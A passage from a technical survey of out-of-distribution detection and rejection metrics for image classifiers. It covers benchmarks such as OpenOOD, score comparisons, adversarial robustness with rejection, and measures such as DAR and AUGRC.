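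The false positive rate at 95% true positives is measured at one threshold, the strictest that accepts at least 95% of the known images. With five known images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 60%. Three of the five calculators also pass, which gives a false positive rate of 60%.

Some papers, such as *OpenOOD v1.5*, treat unknown images as the positives instead, so the threshold has to reject at least 95% of them. In the example, that means rejecting everything up to 98%, which also rejects four of the five known images, a false positive rate of 80%. The AUROC is the same either way, but the two false positive rates are not comparable. Most of the rates below use the first definition, with known images as the positives. Neither AUROC nor the false positive rate measures whether the accepted phones and radios get the right labels.

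### Softmax, logit and energy scores

Three common scores use only the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Energy is usually defined with a minus sign, so that unfamiliar inputs have high energy. The formula above reverses the sign so that a higher score means "known", as it does for the other two scores.

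The definition of softmax gives $\log S_{\text{softmax}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$, so the softmax score doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 4 and 0 give the same 98% confidence as logits of 10 and 6, but the largest logit rises from 4 to 10 and the energy score from 4.02 to 10.02. If unfamiliar images activate a network only weakly, the logit and energy scores can therefore detect some that the softmax score misses. These two scores usually behave alike, because they never differ by more than $\log K$, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

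Other scores use the features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $e(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features within classes. It measures the distance to the nearest class, and a deviation counts for more in directions in which the training images vary little. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to individual training images instead.

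### Near and far unknown classes in OpenOOD

How hard the test is depends heavily on which unknown classes it uses. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) defined unknown classes as near if their images differ from the training data only in content, and as far if the images also look obviously different in style.

For small images, *OpenOOD v1.5* separates near from far data sets by content. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets contain other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this, so the benchmark sorts the data sets for ImageNet by how hard they were for existing detectors. The near sets for ImageNet are therefore harder by construction, and low scores on them are not independent evidence that classes are harder to detect when they resemble the training classes.

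The benchmark also uses separate data for tuning and testing. Many scores have adjustable settings, and earlier work often chose them using the test images. In this benchmark, researchers tune on unknown classes that do not appear in the test. Methods that train on examples of unknown classes must also use classes that are absent from the test. In the benchmark's first version, some of those training classes reappeared in the test, which turned it into ordinary classification.

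### Known classes in the "unknown" set

These tests assume that the unknown images show no known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet and found that many showed a known class. The share was 59.5% in Places, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, but only 4.9% in OpenImage-O. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses SSB-hard as a near set and Textures as a far one.

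Some of these errors come from overlapping class names. The Places set includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Others come from objects in the background. One image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the oranges behind it do belong to one. A strong network recognised the oranges, and its confidence counted as a mistake. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

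Contamination can lower scores substantially. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every unknown image below every known one, but 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard are stray known images that score like any other known image. Each stray image would rank below a known test image only half the time, so the AUROC would be $1 - 0.416/2$, or about 79%. On cleaned samples of four popular sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured much lower false positive rates. The Mahalanobis score gained more than the softmax score, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between methods.

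Their replacement, NINCO, covers 64 classes, and they inspected all 5,879 images themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. The task remains hard with cleaned data. The best detector on NINCO accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels.

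Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 tests from simple synthetic images, such as plain black or noise. Some of the scores that best separated natural photographs of new objects failed these tests badly. With one network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every all-black image, which a broken camera could easily produce.

### Why no score wins everywhere

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three leading methods on 16 pairs of known and unknown data sets and found none inherently better than the others. Larger comparisons have found the same. The table gives the AUROC results for standard networks in *OpenOOD v1.5*, in percent. ASH removes or rescales some of the features before computing a score.

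| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours is the best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the softmax score on near classes in ImageNet.

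The best detector also depends on how the network was trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the network type, the training method and the data set. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near unknown classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features matched them on more distant ones. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of an image's features a simplified model of the training features fails to reproduce. They also describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes and found that no detector was best for every recipe.

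More recent methods show the same dependence. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, train a small network on known images to predict how the features change from one layer to the next, and treat large prediction errors as a sign of an unknown class. Across 38 networks, adding this signal to a version of the Mahalanobis score lowered the false positive rate in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. It helped in every CIFAR comparison, but in only 27 of 38 on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. Adding the signal to a nearest-neighbour score improved two 12-block transformers by 21 and 10 points. Adding it to another score improved one of them by 6 points and made the other worse by almost 1.

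A ranking of scores therefore applies to particular networks and unknown classes. Clean accuracy is one network property that affects the ranking, but it does not determine which score will work best.

### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve the problem. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what separates either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs, the network can label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. Feature-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is uncertain which known label to give. Both properties may be absent for an image of an unknown class and present for an image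 of a known one.

One network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. The opposite error, mistaking a known class for a new one, occurs in ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several classes. The correct label for these photographs is ambiguous, so networks rightly give uncertain predictions, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

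To test how well a network's features distinguish known from unknown images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error on ImageNet-OOD stayed above 5%. They call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, but the test only shows a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Separately, using the unknown images to choose the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unknown set worsened results on others. The best directions therefore can't be chosen without access to the unknown images.

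Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. This weakens an example from Li and colleagues, who present them as unknown images with low uncertainty. Logit-based scores did no better than chance on these images, but some of the confident answers may have been right.

A common remedy is to add an extra class for "anything else", but this works only if the class's training examples resemble what arrives later. One network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

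Modeling how likely each input is under the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, with mean 0 for known inputs and mean 2 for unknown ones. A perfect model of the known data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be unknown. Using this likelihood to detect unknown inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger values as more likely to be unknown gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing that unknown inputs tend to be larger.

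The same requirement limits the alternative that Li and colleagues recommend, estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such an estimate needs assumptions about the other distribution, and nobody has examples of every input a classifier might receive, so an imperfect score can still be worth using. Most scores in the table above separate far unknown classes from known ones with an AUROC of around 90%, and Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally improves detection.

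Researchers can also predict which imperfect score will suit a network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a network's features cluster by class, then used them to predict a shortlist of scores for each network without showing that network any unknown images. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and applied it to another. The best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest fixed choice did. This comparison is somewhat generous, because someone still has to pick from the shortlist.

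Part of the apparent failure also comes from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose unknown set included a class from training, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still treats its finding as complementary to the critique, because a gap remained between ordinary detectors and ones with access to the unknown data. The critique therefore holds against the idea of a detector that works for any unknown class, but not against using a score on the kinds of unknown classes it has been tested on.

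### Corrupted and attacked inputs

The standard test uses clean images of both known and new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* also has a version that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes, all of which the detector should accept. In the ImageNet test with near classes, adding these images lowered the AUROC of the softmax score from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than 10 points. Changes in an image's appearance therefore affect the detection scores even when its class is known.

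Corruption can make unknown images harder to reject, even though the training data contains few blurred or noisy images. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 types of corruption and found that they could make rejection either harder or easier. Blur and geometric changes multiplied the Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate by about five on two sets of photographs, but lowered it slightly on handwritten digits.

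They then let an attacker use projected gradient descent to change each unknown image by up to 8/255 per pixel value. The attacker aimed to make the detector accept the image and the classifier give it a chosen label. The table gives false positive rates in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and ImageNet photographs as the unknown. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax function to sharpen the confidence score. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for images from a separate collection.

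| Detector | Standard model, unaltered | Standard model, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 49.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 88.7 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1 | 100.0 | 68.6 | 65.6 |

Adversarial training made the attacks less effective, but it also made the detectors much worse on unaltered images. Song and colleagues found that the features of known and unknown images overlapped far more after this training. In two rows, the rate for attacked images is lower than the rate for unaltered images, possibly because the attack also had to produce a particular label. An attacker who only wants an image accepted can leave it unaltered, so the worst-case rate for ODIN is at least 72.8%.

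An attacker can also make known images look unknown, for example to stop a vehicle from recognising a road sign. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tested attacks in both directions. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with CIFAR-100 as the unknown set and the same limit of 8/255.

| Training method | No attack | Known images attacked | Unknown images attacked | Both attacked |
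|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 91.4 | 3.3 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| TRADES | 71.7 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 44.5 |
| HALO | 83.4 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 48.9 |

An AUROC near zero means that the attack has reversed the ranking, so almost every unknown image scores higher than almost every known one. ATOM trains on attacked unknown images but not on attacked known ones, and it has almost no protection against attacks on known images. TRADES trains the classifier to keep its outputs steady when known images change slightly. HALO does this for both known images and a separate collection of outliers. It also trains the classifier to label the known images correctly and to give the outliers evenly spread probabilities.

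HALO scores about 7 points lower than outlier exposure on unaltered images, and it still does no better than chance when both the known and unknown images are attacked. As with robust accuracy, a stronger search for attacks could lower the scores under attack further. The far sets were easier. With textures as the unknown images, HALO scored 96.1% without an attack and 70.6% with both known and unknown images attacked.

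### Flagging only the shifts that harm the task

A detector that rejects every unfamiliar image will also reject many that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose flagging a change only if it affects the classifier's output. If $f$ is one of the classifier's outputs and $p$ the density of the training data, their score is

$$T(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\log p(x) + \Delta f(x),$$

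where $\nabla f$ shows how $f$ responds to each part of the input and $\Delta f$ is the sum of its second derivatives. The score averages zero on the training distribution, under mild conditions. If the inputs come from another density $q$, the average becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\log\tfrac{q(x)}{p(x)}\big],$$

so a shift counts only as far as it points in directions to which $f$ is sensitive.

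For example, suppose the training data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 1 in each direction, and let $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$. Then $\Delta f = 0$ and $\nabla \log p(x) = -x$, so the score is $x_1 - x_2$. Moving all inputs by 10 units along the diagonal $(1,1)$ leaves the average score at 0 and does not change the output of $f$. Moving them by 10 units along $(1,-1)$ raises the average score to 14.1. A score based only on the density of the training data would change equally, on average, under both shifts.

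The idea also worked on handwritten digits. Moving a digit sideways or up and down changed neither the network's accuracy nor the score, while rotating it lowered accuracy and raised the score.

TASTE had mixed results on larger tests. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest average AUROC over adversarial, corrupted and unknown-class images, but only at 63.0%. On the unknown-class sets alone, it scored 76.5%, compared with 85.2% for energy. These tests count every corrupted image as one to detect, even if the classifier labels it correctly, so they do not directly measure TASTE's intended use. The method also needs a good model of the training data's density, and Kozyra and Reinert have no simple test for whether a model is good enough.

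Unknown classes pose a more basic problem, because a change can leave the classifier's output the same and still make every label wrong. For example, the classifier for phones and radios used only their horizontal position. If horizontal and vertical position are independent in the training data, TASTE gives a calculator directly above the phones exactly the same score as a phone.

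## Scoring classification and rejection together

Accuracy and AUROC each measure only part of what a classifier with a rejection threshold does. Accuracy doesn't account for rejected images, while AUROC ignores whether the predicted labels are correct. For example, a ten-class network that gives every known image a higher confidence than every unknown one, but picks its labels at random, has an AUROC of 100%. It would still be unusable because about 90% of its labels for known images would be wrong.

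Reporting both clean accuracy and AUROC does not solve the problem, because researchers usually measure clean accuracy without rejection. As Spratling points out, that figure does not describe the classifier people would use once the threshold is in place. Averaging the two numbers makes no sense either, because guessing gives an AUROC of 50% but an accuracy of 10% on ten classes.

Spratling also objects that the usual false positive rate uses a separate threshold for each unknown data set, but it does so only when the unknown images are treated as the positive class.

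The standard test for unknown classes has another flaw. It penalises a detector for rejecting any known image, even one that the classifier mislabels. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), the preprint of the 2024 benchmark on which Spratling built, Zhu, Chen and colleagues found that this can change which of two detectors scores better. On a ResNet-50 network, the largest softmax output had a false positive rate 27.5 points worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on gradients. When they counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly as known, it was 16.6 points better.

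### Four outcomes and one threshold

Zhu and colleagues propose judging each rejection by whether the label would have been right. There are four possible outcomes:

| Decision | Label would be right | Label would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Success (TP) | Error (FP) |
| Reject | Error (FN) | Success (TN) |

For an image of an unknown class, every label is wrong, so only the right-hand column applies. The detection error rate (DER) is the share of errors among all test images, and Spratling's detection accuracy rate (DAR) is the share of successes:

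$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{FN+FP}{TP+FN+FP+TN}, \qquad \mathrm{DAR} = 1-\mathrm{DER} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

The same idea appears in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), which treats detecting unknown classes and detecting wrong labels as complementary parts of reliability.

Both measures need a threshold. Spratling sets it so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly, then uses the same threshold for every other kind of data. Zhu and colleagues set theirs on the training images that the classifier labels correctly. Networks tend to be more confident on their training images, so this threshold probably rejects more than 5% of the correctly labelled test images.

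Spratling also averages the results differently, computing one DAR for each of the five kinds of data and then averaging those. Zhu and colleagues averaged over eight data sets, four of which contained unknown classes, so adding a fifth such set would have given unknown classes more weight.

Spratling's benchmark uses the largest softmax output as its confidence score. Zhu and colleagues compared nine scores on 45 classifiers and found that none consistently beat it by a significant margin. However, small differences between scores can depend on the threshold. On the VGG19 network, when the threshold accepted 99% of the correctly labelled training images, the average DER was 31.8% for the softmax score and 33.7% for ReAct, which limits unusually large features before computing the energy score. When the threshold accepted 95%, the average was 21.8% for the softmax score and 21.2% for ReAct.

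### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The threshold accepts 893 (95%) of these and rejects 40 of the 60 mislabelled images. The DAR is then (893 + 40)/1,000, or 93.3%. The table continues the example with invented counts for 1,000 images of each other kind, all with the same threshold.

| Kind | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | DAR (%) |
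|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 893 | 47 | 20 | 40 | 93.3 |
| Corrupted | 640 | 110 | 80 | 170 | 81.0 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 10 | 940 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Novel-class | – | – | 260 | 740 | 74.0 |
| Unrecognisable | – | – | 380 | 620 | 62.0 |

The overall score is the average of the last column, 63.1%.

On clean data, the DAR depends on only two quantities. If $a$ is the clean accuracy and $q$ the share of mislabelled images that the classifier rejects,

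$$\mathrm{DAR}_{\text{clean}} = 0.95\,a + q\,(1-a).$$

In the example, the DAR is slightly lower than the 94% accuracy because the threshold rejects 47 correct predictions and only 40 wrong ones. For the DAR to be at least as high as the accuracy, a classifier with 94% accuracy must reject at least 78% of its mistakes, while one with 77% accuracy needs to reject only 17%. The DAR can therefore easily exceed the accuracy on difficult data sets.

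The formula also gives a low score to the network that labels at random, whose DAR on clean data is 14% despite its perfect AUROC. The network's accuracy is 10%, and its confidence is unrelated to which labels are right, so it rejects only 5% of its mistakes.

### Measures designed for attacked images

Researchers working on adversarial examples had already developed measures that allow rejection. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set the threshold $\tau$ to accept 99% of correctly labelled clean images and compute

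$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]},$$

where $c$ is the confidence and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images with at least one permitted version that passes the threshold. The numerator counts those with a version that passes and gets a wrong label. If 990 of 1,000 images have a version that passes, and an attacker can turn 396 of them into accepted mistakes, the confidence-thresholded robust error is 40%.

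This measure cannot score a classifier that correctly rejects every image in an unknown-class test, because both sums are zero.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a measure called robust risk with detection. Under this measure, a classifier succeeds on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either rejects or correctly labels every permitted altered version. Because it must accept the clean version, a classifier can't succeed by rejecting everything.

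Tramèr proves a limit on how much easier it is to reject altered images than to label them correctly. Suppose a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of $x$ changed by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker changes $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the classifier accepts the altered image, its label is right. If it rejects the image, we can search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the classifier accepts, and use that input's label. Such an input exists, because $x$ itself is within range. Every input in range is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so any label the classifier accepts there is right. This procedure therefore labels the image correctly without rejection, for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$.

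The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can still be used to check published claims. A claim of 90% robustness with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known result at 4/255 was about 79% in 2021, without extra training data. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied far more robustness than the best known classifiers had. Later attacks had completely broken many of them.

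Under the same measure, a classifier can also reject images with tiny changes without lowering its score. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and changes limited to 0.4. A network trained by Stutz and colleagues' method rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and scored 75.5% on Tramèr's measure. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some version changed by 0.02 or less.

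Their alternative, robustness with rejection, adds a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For changes up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, both a wrong label and a rejection count as errors. For larger changes up to $\varepsilon$, only a wrong label does. The error rate is

$$R(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\ne y],\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\text{reject}\}]\Big\}\Big].$$

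Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary robust error, and $\alpha=0$ gives Tramèr's measure. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve so that users can apply their own penalty for rejection. If that penalty falls linearly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the perturbation limit, the expected loss is the area under the curve. For the MNIST network, the error is at least 24.5% at $\alpha=0$ and at least 99.3% from $\alpha=0.05$ onwards, so the expected loss is at least 95.6%.

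Chen and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, if a classifier is modified to reject every input within $\delta\varepsilon$ of its boundary, where $\delta$ is now a fraction, the resulting $R(\alpha)$ is at most the original's robust error under a perturbation limit of $\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\,(1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\delta = 1/4$, $R(\alpha)$ is at most the original's robust error at 6/255, as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1/2. The guaranteed benefit disappears once $\alpha$ reaches 3/4. With $\delta=1/2$ and $\alpha=0$, the limit is halved, the same factor as in Tramèr's proof.

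Spratling objects that these measures judge a rejection by how the image was made. Rejecting an illegible handwritten letter counts as an error under the measures from Tramèr and from Chen and colleagues because the image is unaltered. If images from unknown classes also count as unaltered, a classifier that rejects them all scores zero. The objection is fair for a benchmark of five kinds of data, but these measures were meant for attacks on known classes. Their advantage over DAR in that setting is that they include a search over all permitted changes.

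### Risk–coverage curves

DAR and the measures from Stutz and colleagues and from Tramèr each use a single threshold. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted images that it mislabels. In the worked example, the classifier accepts 913 of the 1,000 clean images and mislabels 20 of those, so its coverage is 91.3% and its selective risk is 2.2%. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better.

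Jäger and colleagues used this measure in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) to compare confidence scores under many kinds of shift. They argued for testing the classifier and its confidence score together, because the choice of score can affect the classifier too. Their results also show that one kind of test data is not enough. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit ranked twelfth among confidence scores on clean images but first when CIFAR-100 supplied the unknown classes.

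Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including Jäger, found in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a single confident mistake has too large an effect on the AURC. This happens because selective risk divides by the number of accepted images, which is very small at the start of the curve. With 1,000 images, a mistake at the highest confidence adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle of the ranking.

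As a result, the AURC can favour a classifier that is worse in every respect. Suppose two classifiers each label 20 images, ranked from most to least confident:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the mistakes | 1, 19, 20 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | 67% | 56% |
| AURC | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| AUGRC | 5.8% | 9.5% |

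B makes more mistakes and ranks them less well, but its AURC is better. The last row is the correction by Traub and colleagues. They divide the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all images, which they call the generalised risk, and use the area under that curve, the AUGRC. For large test sets it is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. It falls whenever either of them improves.

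The correction also matters for real networks, where it changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked best on five of six data sets. On CIFAR-10, the AURC rated one score better than another even though it was worse in both accuracy and ranking, because the competing classifier made a few very confident mistakes. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or had wrong labels in the data set, so the AURC magnified the effect of labelling errors.

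Generalised risk also connects these curves to DAR. On the clean images in the worked example, generalised risk is 2.0% at Spratling's threshold. The classifier labels a further 4.7% of the images correctly but rejects them. Subtracting both figures from 100% gives the DAR of 93.3%.

The area metrics are harder to use in a benchmark that tests each kind of data separately. On a set that contains only unknown classes, accuracy is zero, so the AUGRC is always 50%, however good the confidence score is. Researchers have to mix in images of known classes, and the result then depends on the proportions. DAR avoids this because its threshold comes from the clean data. Spratling also argues that a working system needs a fixed threshold anyway. Traub and colleagues accept fixed thresholds for judging a particular application, but consider them too narrow for comparing methods in general.

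### When a rejection counts as a success

DAR counts rejecting a phone as a success if the classifier would have labeled it a radio. A classifier that mislabels every attacked image but rejects them all therefore scores 100% on adversarial data, the same as one that labels them all correctly. These results are very different for a self-driving car. Chen and colleagues give the example of an altered speed-limit sign. If the car's classifier rejects the sign, the car may be unable to choose a response and may need a person to take over. An attacker could therefore cause harm just by getting signs rejected.

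Spratling replies that rejection exists to prevent unreliable answers, and a rejected sign is usually safer than a misread one. This justifies some credit for the rejection, but not necessarily full credit.

Since the threshold always rejects 5% of the right answers, the highest possible DAR on clean data is $1-0.05a$, which falls as accuracy $a$ rises. A perfectly accurate classifier can score only 95%, while one with 50% accuracy scores 97.5% if it rejects all its mistakes. In practice, few classifiers reject their mistakes so reliably. Still, it would be sensible to report the share of images that a classifier both accepts and labels correctly alongside the DAR, which would be 95% for the perfect classifier and 47.5% for the other.

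Tramèr's proof is a reason to doubt very high adversarial scores that come from rejection. Suppose the classifier in the worked example did reject or correctly label every permitted change up to 8/255. It accepts and correctly labels 89.3% of clean images, so a slow classifier with 89.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 would have to exist, about ten points above the best result Tramèr cited. A score near 100% would more likely mean that the attack had failed to find changes that fool the classifier.

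### Whether the attack is strong enough

Spratling creates the adversarial images with AutoAttack, which searches for a wrong label but does not try to get that label past a rejection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the attack makes the classifier label a phone as a radio with 55% confidence. The classifier rejects the image, which counts as a success under DAR. A slightly larger change, still within the limit, might have produced "radio" with 95% confidence, which the classifier would have accepted.

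Stutz and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid this problem. Most maximise the network's confidence in the strongest wrong class. They found that testing defences based on rejection requires a more thorough search. On photographs of house numbers, the strongest of 84 attack runs produced an error of 23.6% for their own network, but taking the worst result for each image across all runs raised it to 39.1%. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the error rose from 52.1% to 56.0%.

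The adversarial DAR therefore probably overstates the performance of classifiers that rely on rejection. For a standard model, the score cannot be much too high, since Spratling's scored only 3.6% on CIFAR-10. Measuring how much the score falls for models that reject many attacked images would require repeating the test with attacks aimed at the rejection threshold.

A full worst-case version of DAR would be much stricter. If a permitted change gives a correctly classified clean image a wrong label, then somewhere on the straight line between the two images the label switches away from the right class, and the two leading classes have equal softmax outputs there. If the confidence at that point is below the threshold, the classifier rejects correctly labeled images just before the switch. If it is above the threshold, the classifier accepts mislabeled images just after the switch. DAR counts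 both as errors. Rejection could therefore never prevent an error on an image that an attacker can push over the boundary, and the benchmark credits rejection in such cases only because it tests particular attacked images.

### Weights and costs

The average over five kinds of data gives each a weight of 20%, so unknown classes make up 40% of the score. Few applications receive such a mixture. If 90% of the inputs are clean, 8% are corrupted and 2% are from unknown classes, the classifier in the worked example handles 91.9% of them correctly, compared with its average score of 63.1%. If an attacker can choose the input, the most relevant figure is the lowest of the five, 5.0%.

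Spratling defends the average by arguing that it allows overall comparison, and that leaving out a kind of data amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Spratling also reports the five scores separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

DAR also penalizes accepting a wrong label and rejecting a right one equally. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong label carries a penalty of 10 and rejecting a right one carries a penalty of 1. On the 1,000 clean images, the 20 accepted wrong labels and 47 rejected right ones give a total penalty of 247. Now suppose a looser threshold accepts 99% of the right labels but rejects only 25 of the 60 wrong ones. The DAR rises from 93.3% to 95.6%, but with 35 wrong labels accepted and 9 right ones rejected, the total penalty rises to 359.

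If the penalty is $c_w$ for a wrong label and $c_r$ for an unnecessary rejection, the classifier should accept an image only when the chance that its label is right exceeds $c_w/(c_w+c_r)$. This threshold is 50% when the penalties are equal and 91% when they are 10 and 1. Benchmark designers can't know these penalties in advance, but anyone who has the four counts for each kind of data can apply their own.

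## Experiments that train the same network in different ways

Two published classifiers usually differ in architecture, training data and training method, so comparing their scores doesn't show which difference caused a gap. Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by training the same architecture several times on the same data and changing only the training method. Any gap then comes from the method or from chance. Repeating each run with new random starting weights shows how large the chance differences are.

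Spratling compared five methods of training ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights, by using each method to train three networks for CIFAR-10 and three for CIFAR-100. Each score below is an average over three networks.

### The five training methods

The baseline method randomly shifts training images by a few pixels and flips some of them left to right. Each of the other four methods does this too and adds one change.

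Noise training adds random noise to every pixel. The noise's standard deviation varies from image to image, between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Some images therefore stay almost clean, while others become hard to recognise. Adversarial training replaces each image with an adversarial example, made with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

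PixMix (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training photographs with pictures unrelated to the classes. These pictures are 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures that strongly activate one part of a neural network. The method starts with a photograph or an altered copy of it, then blends it up to four times, by addition or multiplication, each time with one of the collected pictures or another altered copy of the photograph. The result keeps the photograph's label.

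RegMixup builds on an older method, Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a phone and a radio become a half-and-half image, and the network should give each class 50%. A network trained with Mixup alone never sees an unblended image. As Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *RegMixup*, it becomes unsure about everything, which makes unknown classes harder to tell from known ones. They therefore add the ordinary loss on the unblended image:

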